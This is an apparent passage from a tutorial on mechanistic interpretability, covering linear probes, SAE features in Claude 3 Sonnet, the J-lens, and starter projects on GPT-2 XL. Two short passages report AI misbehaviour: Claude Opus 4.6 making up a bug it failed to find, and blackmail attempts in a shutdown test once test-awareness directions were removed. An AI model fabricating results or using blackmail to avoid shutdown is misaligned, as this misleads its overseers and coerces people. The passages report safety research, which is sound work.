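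*W* = (*A*ᵀ*A* + *λI*)⁻¹ *A*ᵀ*Y*

Each row of *A* contains the activations for one name, *Y* contains the true coordinates or dates, *I* is the identity matrix, and *λ* sets the penalty on large weights. The table shows *R*² on new names, using activations from 60% of the way through the model. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

| What the probe predicts | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
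|---|---|---|
| Places around the world | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year a historical figure died | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of a song, film or book | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Date of a news headline | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The scores rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer scored hardly any better. Asking for the location in the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores noticeably. For headlines, reading the activations at an added full stop worked better than at the last word.

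The probe could produce a map that the model doesn't have. For example, if the model has a separate direction for each country, a probe could add these directions, weighting each by its country's latitude, and so place every city at the centre of its country. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country and then tested them on that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing gives 0.5.

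In Llama-2 70B, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe was trained without the country it was tested on. The probe tended to place the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has a map of its own. The evidence for dates is stronger, since leaving out a century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. They also report individual neurons that track place or time, and use simple interventions to argue that the model uses these neurons.

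Dates can lie on a curve even when a linear probe recovers them perfectly. For example, if a model stored a date *t* as the two numbers (*t*, *t*²), the dates would form a parabola, but a linear probe could still recover *t*. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) looks for such curves halfway through Llama-2 7B, using 29,503 works released between 1950 and 2020. Instead of predicting only the year, it fits several smooth functions of the year that a linear readout of the activations can predict. Together these functions trace the shape the dates form.

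### Weekdays on a circle

Days of the week are harder to put on a line, because Sunday comes just before Monday. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), by Engels and colleagues, reports that some models arrange them in a circle. An idealised version gives each day a seventh of a turn:

| Day | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
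| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first number is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, so you can't tell them apart by it. The second is different for every day, but sorting by it puts the days out of order (Wednesday, Tuesday, Thursday, Monday, Friday, Sunday, Saturday). Any other single axis would also flatten the circle, so the days would no longer form a loop. A direction pointing at Tuesday would still detect Tuesday, with a reading of 1 for Tuesday and 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday.

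Arranging the days in a circle makes them easy to add. "Two days after Saturday" means turning two-sevenths of the way around the circle, from Saturday to Monday. On a straight scale from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, adding two to Saturday would give 8, which doesn't correspond to any day.

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to search automatically for features that need more than one dimension. They found circular features for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to add days and months, which is stronger evidence for these features than a circle in a plot of the activations.

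They also report that the circles represent time continuously, so points between two days are meaningful. Researchers are still examining this claim. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) points out that an activation might also fall between Tuesday and Wednesday because the surrounding text may have shifted the positions of all seven days together. To separate the two explanations, the researchers took passages ending in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the seven in turn. Subtracting the average of the seven activations removes any shift they share. Anyone who plots weekdays in GPT-2 XL should do the same before concluding that a point between two days represents a time between them.

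### The middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known middle-layer features were found with SAEs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They expected the middle layer to contain abstract features. The residual stream is narrower than an MLP layer, so training an SAE on it takes less compute. It also adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, which helps if the model has spread a feature over several layers.

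| SAE | Latents | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| Small | about 1 million | 2% |
| Medium | about 4 million | 35% |
| Large | about 34 million | 65% |

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Examining single neurons would not have revealed most of these latents. For 82% of the latents in a random sample from the small SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

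One latent in the large SAE responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activations fitted this description. Strong activations nearly always did, while some weaker ones were for other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. The latent was also the most active one on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and it responded to photographs of the bridge although the SAE was trained only on text. These results show that the latent isn't tied to particular English words. The researchers found it difficult to measure how much text about the bridge fails to activate it.

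In "Scaling Monosemanticity", fixing a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest normal activation made Claude describe itself as the bridge. This confirms that the latent's direction affects the output as expected. But the latent would never reach that activation in normal use, so the experiment doesn't show what it does at its usual strength.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested whether a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet represents errors in code. The latent was active on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, but not on typos in English prose. It also responded to division by zero, so it wasn't just detecting misspellings in code. Raising its activation on correct code made Claude predict an error message, and lowering it on faulty code made Claude predict the result the code would have given without the bug.

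### Finding the steps of an answer

Removing latents on ordinary prompts gives better evidence of what the model normally uses. Templeton and colleagues asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. To answer "Sacramento", Claude has to connect Bryant with California. They ranked latents with a quick estimate of the effect of removing each one:

attribution = *f* · (∇[logit(Sacramento) − logit(Albany)] · *d*)

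where *f* is the latent's activation, *d* its decoder direction, and ∇ the gradient with respect to the residual stream. They then removed the latents one at a time to check. The two measures had a correlation of 0.8.

The five latents with the largest effects responded to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the question asked for the team's biggest rival instead, the latents for Bryant and the Lakers still mattered, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect, as we would expect if Claude uses these latents as steps towards the particular answer.

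Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects, and the California latent ranked 97th by activation. Someone who reads just the most active latents on a prompt can therefore miss the ones that matter for the answer.

For the prompt "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", two middle-layer latents did the most to make Claude favour "sad" over "happy". One responded to wanting to be alone and the other to sadness. So by the middle layer, Claude has already begun to infer John's mood, which the prompt never names.

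### Truth, refusal and the assistant's character

Marks and Tegmark's direction for truth in LLaMA-2 has passed causal tests and tests on new kinds of statements. But Templeton and colleagues warn that activity in Claude 3 Sonnet's latents for lying and deception isn't evidence that the model is lying. A latent that responds to a character lying in a novel, for example, represents the idea of a lie.

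In Qwen3-1.7B, the refusal direction that He and colleagues chose by its causal effects comes from about 64% of the way through the model. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a latent for harmful content had the highest attribution for "cannot" when a user asked how to make methamphetamine. The latent also responds to descriptions of violence, drug use and theft, so it seems to represent harm, which is one reason for refusing, rather than refusal itself.

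Another latent in the same model responds to dialogue and to the idea of an assistant. Setting it to minus two times its highest activation made Claude drop its usual assistant manner and answer more like a person. The latent came from an SAE trained on ordinary text, without conversations in Claude's chat format. This suggests that Claude's character as an assistant draws partly on ideas about assistants in its training text.

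### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used Claude's own vocabulary to search for concepts the model could put into words if later text called for them.

Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, refines the logit lens, which works poorly far from the last layer. The J-lens measures how a small change in the residual stream at layer *ℓ* affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. It averages this over 1,000 texts:

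*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ

reading = softmax(*W*_U · norm(*J*_ℓ *h*_ℓ))

Setting *J*_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Averaging picks out a general tendency to output a word, rather than an activation's effect in one text. For GPT-2 XL, *J*_ℓ would be a 1,600 by 1,600 matrix for each layer. The Hugging Face article *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, and Neuronpedia has J-lens readings for open models, so beginners can try the J-lens too.

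For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens finds "spider" in Claude Sonnet 4.5's intermediate layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Swapping the strengths of the directions for "spider" and "ant", while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions with randomly chosen replacements, the swap produced the answer that matched the replacement 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

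Swapping the animals, which are the unspoken step, took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by about 17% of the model's depth. This supports the view that the model first identifies the animal and then works out the number of legs. If the "spider" direction worked only because it contains some of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The J-lens also provides causal evidence of concepts shared across languages. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the intermediate layers contained the English words "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. Swapping the English words for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to the word for "long".

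The model relies on such a direction for some tasks but not others. When Claude was given a Spanish passage, swapping the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one made it say that the passage was in French, and name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. But Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, so it must also represent the language in some other way. Testing only the continuation would have suggested that the "Spanish" direction had no effect.

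### Emotions and awareness of a test

The J-lens shows signs of emotions and of the assistant's character even when the output doesn't mention them. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program and decided to make one up. As it changed course, "panic" appeared in the readings, followed by "fake". This is a single example, and the readings alone don't show that anything like panic caused the decision. Comparisons with a base model suggest that some of these reactions come from later training. After that training, words for empathy or safety concerns appear while Claude is still reading the user's message.

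An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives causal evidence for a related property, recognising that a situation is a test. In an artificial scenario, Claude learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Claude mentioned a test in 71% of runs and never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still declined in the other 167, so recognising the test was only one of its reasons for not attempting blackmail.

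Removing the ten most active J-lens directions at each token, in layers 38% to 54% of the way through the model, also made Claude's descriptions of experience more detached. Random changes of the same size had little effect. But the removal also made Claude's descriptions of another person's feelings more detached, so these directions seem to support emotional description in general rather than an emotion of Claude's own.

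The paper compares the J-lens directions to a global workspace, a term from neuroscience. People can describe and deliberately use some of their brain's activity but don't notice most of it, as Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains. The comparison is about the information's function, and the paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache comment on the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They exchanged ideas with Anthropic before publication, and the report changed partly in response to their questions.

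### How deep the finds are

The next table includes only finds with a clear depth, and gives the best evidence for each.

| Find | Model | Depth | Method | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weddings | GPT-2 XL | 13%, where steering worked best | contrasting prompts | causal test |
| Control of attention | GPT-2 Medium | about 60% | neuron weights | causal test |
| Places and dates | Llama-2 | level from about 50% | linear probe | tested detection |
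| Refusal | Qwen3-1.7B | 64% | difference of means | causal test |
| Golden Gate Bridge | Claude 3 Sonnet | 50% | SAE | causal test, at an extreme strength |
| California as a step to "Sacramento" | Claude 3 Sonnet | 50% | SAE | causal test |
| Unspoken steps such as "spider" | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 38% to 92% | J-lens | causal test |

The Claude 3 Sonnet results can't show that the middle is the best place to look, because all three SAEs use activations from the same layer. The results for places and dates are more informative because Gurnee and Tegmark probed every layer. These results fit the idea that abstract information builds up by the midpoint, but also show that it can still be read from much later layers.

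The J-lens range also extends well beyond the middle third. Scaled by depth, it would correspond to roughly layers 18 to 44 of GPT-2 XL. The range could start where it does because the lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the model, so the researchers ran another test without the lens. They blended the embeddings of two countries and put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ...". In early layers, the activations changed gradually with the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the model's depth, the activations switched sharply from one country to the other. Something seems to change at that depth, at least in the Claude model they tested.

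### How much remains unexplained

Striking examples are easier to publish than the many neurons and latents that nobody can explain. Templeton and colleagues chose their main examples because they had straightforward interpretations, and they call the Sacramento prompt "somewhat cherry-picked". Their large SAE has about 12 million latents that aren't dead, so if only one in 100,000 looked meaningful by chance, there would still be 120 convincing examples.

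Random samples are a better guide to what a layer usually contains. 100 random latents from the small SAE were clearly easier to explain than 100 random neurons. OpenAI says that the vast majority of its explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons score poorly. Gurnee and colleagues found that at least 95% of the neurons in the GPT-2 models they studied aren't universal, so most neurons may make sense only in combination with others, if at all.

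Even the better methods cover only part of a layer. Claude 3 Sonnet's SAEs left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, and a latent that helps explain the rest may have no known meaning. The J-lens directions account for at most 10% of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's activations. In the strongest version of an experiment that removed the ten most active of these directions at each token, the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but it failed almost all questions that needed an unspoken step. Much of what a middle layer does therefore seems to involve information that the J-lens doesn't detect.

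SAEs are especially likely to miss rare concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the large SAE. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, an SAE had about an even chance of having a latent for a concept whose frequency was roughly one divided by the number of live latents. If this also held for GPT-2 XL, an SAE with 25,600 live latents would probably miss a concept that appears once in 100,000 tokens.

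A model may represent a concept even if no single latent corresponds to it. For example, it might represent New York City with one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for New York State. But Templeton and colleagues think they are probably orders of magnitude short of a complete set of features, even for the one layer they studied. Finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computation than training Claude 3 Sonnet did.

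## Open questions and a first project

Searching the middle layers of GPT-2 XL for interpretable features is still a good way to learn interpretability. However, it is much less likely than it was in 2022 to produce a result that other researchers will use, so a newcomer should spend about 20 hours on it as a first project and then move to a newer model.

### The case for and against

GPT-2 XL runs on a single GPU, and most experiments on it finish within minutes. There is also plenty left to examine, since OpenAI's explanations cover all 307,200 neurons but the audit by Huang and colleagues tested the explanations for only 300.

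*How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (Nanda, 2025) recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. The four techniques it lists as essential are activation patching, linear probing, using SAEs and reading top-activating examples. A project on GPT-2 XL can give practice in all of them except SAEs, since there seems to be no public SAE for the model.

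Nanda no longer sends beginners to browse neurons. Most of his suggested starter projects extend recent papers or examine newer models, for example by repeating Marks and Tegmark's truth probes on a more modern model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), gives a wider view of the field's questions. Nanda wrote it with researchers from Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other groups. He recommends it as a quick survey but warns readers not to defer to it too much, because opinionated researchers each wrote their own sections.

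The age of the model is a drawback. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why a Google DeepMind team gave up on completely reverse-engineering models and now works on problems with measurable benefits for safety. The team doesn't count tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small among its "robustly useful" settings, because a finding there may be a quirk that doesn't generalise. GPT-2 XL is twelve times as large, but the same worry applies.

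Agents built on language models, such as SAGE, can also do much of the browsing, so another list of neuron labels adds little. Careful tests are more useful, because so many automatic labels turned out to be wrong.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability by whether it enables concrete decisions outside the field. Google DeepMind gives an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0%, but partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, using the same kind of method that Turner and colleagues used on GPT-2 XL. The skills learned on GPT-2 XL therefore transfer to newer models, even if the findings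 don't.

Some researchers have defended the older goal. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, compares understanding a model's mechanisms to using a debugger instead of adding print statements. He also expects understanding to carry over to future models better than fixes that work for unknown reasons. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once interpretability has to beat simpler methods on a metric, only the work that wins the comparison survives, whether or not it produced understanding.

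The argument from Newton and Darwin is weak because it leaves out the basic research that led nowhere. Gao's argument is better, but it doesn't support browsing neurons in GPT-2 XL either, because his team trains new models with sparse connections. In those models, half a dozen neurons and attention channels can explain a simple behavior. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* treats both positions as partly right but incomplete.

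For a small project, the two sides differ less than they seem to. Google DeepMind accepts a falsifiable prediction, preferably about the model's behavior, as the test of a project about understanding. For example, the prediction that adding a certain direction makes GPT-2 XL continue neutral stories sadly could clearly fail, whereas the claim that a neuron represents sadness is hard to check. Each of the six questions below has a first experiment that could prove a prediction wrong.

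### Does GPT-2 XL have the abstract concepts on Nanda's list?

The steering results for weddings and conspiracy theories suggest that it might, but no one has yet searched directly for Christmas, sadness and the rest.

Some concepts on the list are harder to test than others. A passage about Pokémon usually contains the word or the name of a creature, so a "Pokémon neuron" may only detect a few tokens. A passage can be sad without containing any sad words, so a neuron that tracked sadness would be more impressive.

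The first experiment is to write passages that imply a concept without naming it, then test whether a probe on the middle layers detects the concept better than a word-count baseline. The concept is present if the probe outperforms the baseline on texts from a new source by a margin chosen in advance. It has its own neuron if a single neuron performs nearly as well as the probe and its activations still match the label on ordinary text. The 20-hour project below runs this experiment on the concept of Christmas.

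### Does any neuron keep one meaning over its whole range?

The audit of OpenAI's best explanations is discouraging, but nobody has shown that *no* neuron in GPT-2 XL is consistent.

Nanda's list suggests starting with features that a program can recognise, such as years. A researcher could run a few million tokens through the model, find the neuron that best separates four-digit years from other tokens, and divide its positive activations into ten bands. A program can't always tell the year 1950 from the number in "1950 people", so the researcher would still need to read about 100 examples from each band. If all 100 in a band are years, the true share of years in that band is probably above 97%.

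The lowest activation band will almost always contain unrelated text. To test whether that matters, the researcher can set all activations below some floor to zero and measure how much the model's predictions change. If they hardly change, the weak activations have little effect, and the label only has to hold above the floor.

The answer is yes if even one neuron fits its label at least 95% of the time in every remaining band, on both web pages and novels. A failed search can rule out only the neurons and labels that the researcher tried.

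### How does a feature change from layer to layer?

A probe often works about equally well over many layers, but that doesn't reveal whether the model keeps the feature in one direction or moves it to another. The difference of means is convenient here because the residual stream is a sum. If *θ*⁽ˡ⁾ is the difference of means after layer *l*, then

*θ*⁽³¹⁾ = *θ*⁽¹⁶⁾ + Σ (Δ*a*⁽ˡ⁾ + Δ*m*⁽ˡ⁾), summed over layers 17 to 31

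where Δ*a* and Δ*m* are the differences between the average attention and MLP outputs on texts with the concept and texts without it. This is exact, so the change between the two layers splits into 30 contributions, one for each attention and MLP output. A contribution along *θ*⁽¹⁶⁾ strengthens the feature, one in the opposite direction weakens it, and one at right angles adds something new.

For a first experiment, a researcher could calculate *θ* for one concept at every layer and compare the layers by cosine similarity. Noise also lowers the similarity, so the researcher would first need to measure its effect by splitting the texts in half, calculating *θ* from each half at the same layer, and comparing the two directions. If the halves have a similarity of 0.95, then a similarity of only 0.4 between layers 16 and 31 would mean that the feature's direction has changed, while 0.9 would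 mean that it has mostly stayed the same. Repeating this for ten concepts would show whether there is a common pattern.

### Do features match across models?

Gurnee and colleagues' search for universal neurons needed several versions of each model, trained from different seeds. OpenAI published only one GPT-2 XL, so the same test can't be run on it. But all four GPT-2 models use the same tokenizer, which makes it easy to compare GPT-2 XL with GPT-2 Medium token by token.

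The first experiment is to pick 1,000 random neurons from layers 16 to 31 of GPT-2 XL and find the best match for each among GPT-2 Medium's 98,304 neurons, with random mixtures of neurons as the baseline. Two neurons that detect the word "the" would match perfectly, so the researcher should first subtract each neuron's average activation for the current token, which leaves its response to context.

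The share of neurons that beat the baseline by more than 0.5 would answer the question for this pair of models. If the true share were 1.3%, as it was between copies of GPT-2 Medium, the sample would contain about 13 such neurons, give or take 4. OpenAI trained both models on similar text, so neurons that match between them might not have matches in other model families. Pythia would be a harder test, but it has a different tokenizer, so we would have to compare the models word by word.

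### How can a search find features that aren't single directions?

Researchers don't know how many such shapes exist besides the circles for weekdays and months, or how to find one without already suspecting that it's there.

Months are a better first test than weekdays because they are less likely to appear in the correct order by chance. Seven days can be arranged around a circle in only 360 ways, if rotations and mirror images count as the same. Someone who plots every pair of the ten largest principal components looks at 45 planes, so they have about a 12% chance of seeing the days in the correct order by luck. Twelve months can be arranged in almost 20 million ways.

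The experiment uses the same sentences with each of the 12 months in turn, and subtracts each sentence's average activation, as *Spokes, not a Ring* does for weekdays. Even if the months form a perfect circle, this might only reflect that neighbouring months occur in similar texts. To test whether the model uses the circle, the researcher should first check that GPT-2 XL completes the unchanged sentences correctly, then rotate the activation at "March" by a twelfth of a turn in the circle's plane and let the model continue "The month after March is". If it now favours "May" over "April", and changes of the same size outside the plane have no such effect, the model uses the circle.

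This still starts from a known concept. A search method would have to find the months without labels. A fair test of such a method would be to hide the labels from someone and see whether they can find the circle with it.

### When is a search complete?

Without knowing how many features a layer has, nobody can say what fraction of them a search has found.

A rough estimate is possible with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Two people search the same layer independently. If one finds *n*₁ features, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is

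*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

If one person finds 60 features, the other finds 50, and 20 are in common, the estimated total *N* is 150, of which the two have found 90. But both people will tend to find the easy features. This makes the overlap *m* too large and *N* too small, so *N* is best read as a minimum.

A closed list, such as the 50 US states, gives a more direct measure of how complete a search is. One person uses probes to confirm which states the layer represents, and another searches the layer for features without seeing the list. Finding 95% of the confirmed states would suggest that the search is nearly complete for states, but wouldn't show how complete it is for other features.

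Gao proposes a much stricter standard, under which simulated activations, like those OpenAI used to score single neurons, should be able to replace the model's real ones without making its predictions worse. He says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics his field can come up with, so the field has to use weaker ones. A commenter on his post doubts that full understanding is possible, because answering even one question with certainty means ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model.

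### What one newcomer found

*Untangling an AI model's semantic associations* describes a beginner's project on GPT-2 Small. (LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text that relies on language models, so anyone who wants to build on the figures should rerun the public code.) The project used 70 short texts, ten in each of seven categories such as Python code, mathematics, URLs and conversation, and Bloom's SAEs at layers 6, 8, 10 and 11. For each category, the author took the five latents with the highest peak activations and scored them:

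score = (texts in the category with activation above 5) − (texts outside it with activation above 5)

A category had a "specialist" if its best latent scored above zero.

At first, almost no category had a specialist. The author then found two mistakes in the code. It included the padding that makes short texts as long as the others, and it averaged the activations of all tokens before passing the result to the SAE. The second mistake matters because an SAE's encoder isn't linear. Suppose a latent subtracts 5 from its reading and sets negative results to zero. On six tokens with readings of 12, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, its average activation is 7/6, or about 1.2. Averaging the readings first gives 2, and the latent outputs zero. After both corrections, all seven categories had a specialist in every layer.

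The last step, looking at which tokens activated each specialist, was the most useful because it corrected the labels that the scores had suggested. The mathematics latent responded to symbols such as "+" and "=", including in code, and the Python latent responded mostly to "):" and a few keywords.

Several of the other conclusions need checks that the project lacked:

- **Shuffled labels.** A latent that is strongly active on one text in a category and on nothing else scores 1, which is enough to count. Four of the seven categories had best scores of only 1 or 2. Sorting the 70 texts into seven random groups might well have produced nearly as many specialists.
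- **New texts.** The author chose and scored the latents on the same 70 texts.
- **The length of the stream.** Peak activations rose from about 13 at layer 6 to 37 at layer 11, which the author took as a sign of sharper features. The residual stream also grows with depth, and that alone could explain much of the rise.
- **Matching across layers.** The most common latents had different numbers in each layer, and the author concluded that they were different features. But each layer has its own SAE with its own numbering, so the numbers would differ even for the same feature.

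The author also stopped looking for mistakes once every category had a specialist. Both corrections were right, but the author was much less likely to notice a bug that produced the expected result than one that hid it.

### A 20-hour search for Christmas

This project asks whether the middle layers of GPT-2 XL represent Christmas, and whether one neuron does.

| Step | Hours | When to stop or change course |
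|---|---|---|
| 1. Load the model and print the tokens of a few test sentences | 2 | The model doesn't continue simple sentences sensibly: fix this first |
| 2. Write down the predictions and prepare the texts | 5 | Word counts separate more than 70% of the texts: rewrite them once |
| 3. Probe layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31 | 3 | The probe doesn't clearly beat word counts: go to step 7 |
| 4. Rank all neurons in layers 16 to 31 and retest the best 20 | 2 | None holds up on new texts: go to step 7 |
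| 5. Read the best neuron's activations on ordinary text | 4 | Most strong activations don't fit: revise the label once and test it on new text |
| 6. Fix the neuron at its average and measure the effect | 2 | Stop after one comparison with similar neurons |
| 7. Write up the result | 2 | |

Google DeepMind recommends setting such limits before starting and extending them no more than once. Its own team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising.

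The predictions should include numbers and a date. For example, a researcher might write, "On new texts, the best probe will beat word counts by at least 10 percentage points (80% confident). No single neuron will come within 5 points of the probe (70% confident)." Having written this down, the researcher can't later claim to have expected a 4-point advantage.

The texts are 225 pairs like the one about the glass star and the wet coat, with 100 for the search, 50 for choosing among candidates and 75 for the final test. A second final test uses 75 pairs from old novels, each pair made up of a Christmas scene and a different scene from the same book. A language model can draft the first 225 pairs, but the researcher should read them all, which takes almost three hours at 45 seconds per pair. With 150 passages in each final test, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 3 points, so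 a 10-point advantage is unlikely to be luck.

Steps 3 and 4 should also include a feature that is almost certainly there, such as French text. If the search can't find French either, the problem is probably in the code.

A simple score for step 4 is the share of pairs in which a neuron is more active on the Christmas text. A neuron unrelated to Christmas will score about half on average, but among 102,400 such neurons, the highest score will be about 71 out of 100 by chance. The 50 new pairs help identify these neurons, because a neuron that scored well by chance will usually score only about half on them.

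For step 5, a million tokens of web text are enough. Running the model on them takes minutes on a GPU, and the activations of a single neuron take up 2 MB. Most of the four hours go into reading passages from every part of the activation range, along with a random sample of passages about Christmas on which the neuron was inactive.

Step 6 will probably show a small effect, as removing a French neuron did in the largest Pythia model. The project should therefore compare it with the effect of removing each of about 20 other neurons from the same layer that are active equally often. If removing the Christmas neuron does more damage on Christmas text than removing any of the others, and no more damage elsewhere, the model probably uses it.

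A negative result is more likely, and it can still be useful if the write-up makes clear which kind it is. If the probe finds French but not Christmas, the model may not represent Christmas in a form a linear probe can detect at the last token. If the probe succeeds but no single neuron does, the feature is probably spread over many neurons. If a neuron passes the test on the pairs but responds to many other things in ordinary text, it is polysemantic or has the wrong label.

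The write-up should also state what the search could have missed. A neuron that is truly right on 85% of pairs would score at least 77 out of 100 in the search about 99% of the time, well above the score of the luckiest useless neuron. One that is right on 65% would probably be indistinguishable from the lucky ones. So 100 pairs can rule out a strong Christmas neuron in these layers, but not a weak one. The write-up should also include the original predictions, the texts, the scores for French, the best neuron's score on each set, and a random sample of its activations. With these, the next person can search for sadness or try layers 0 to 15 without repeating the work.
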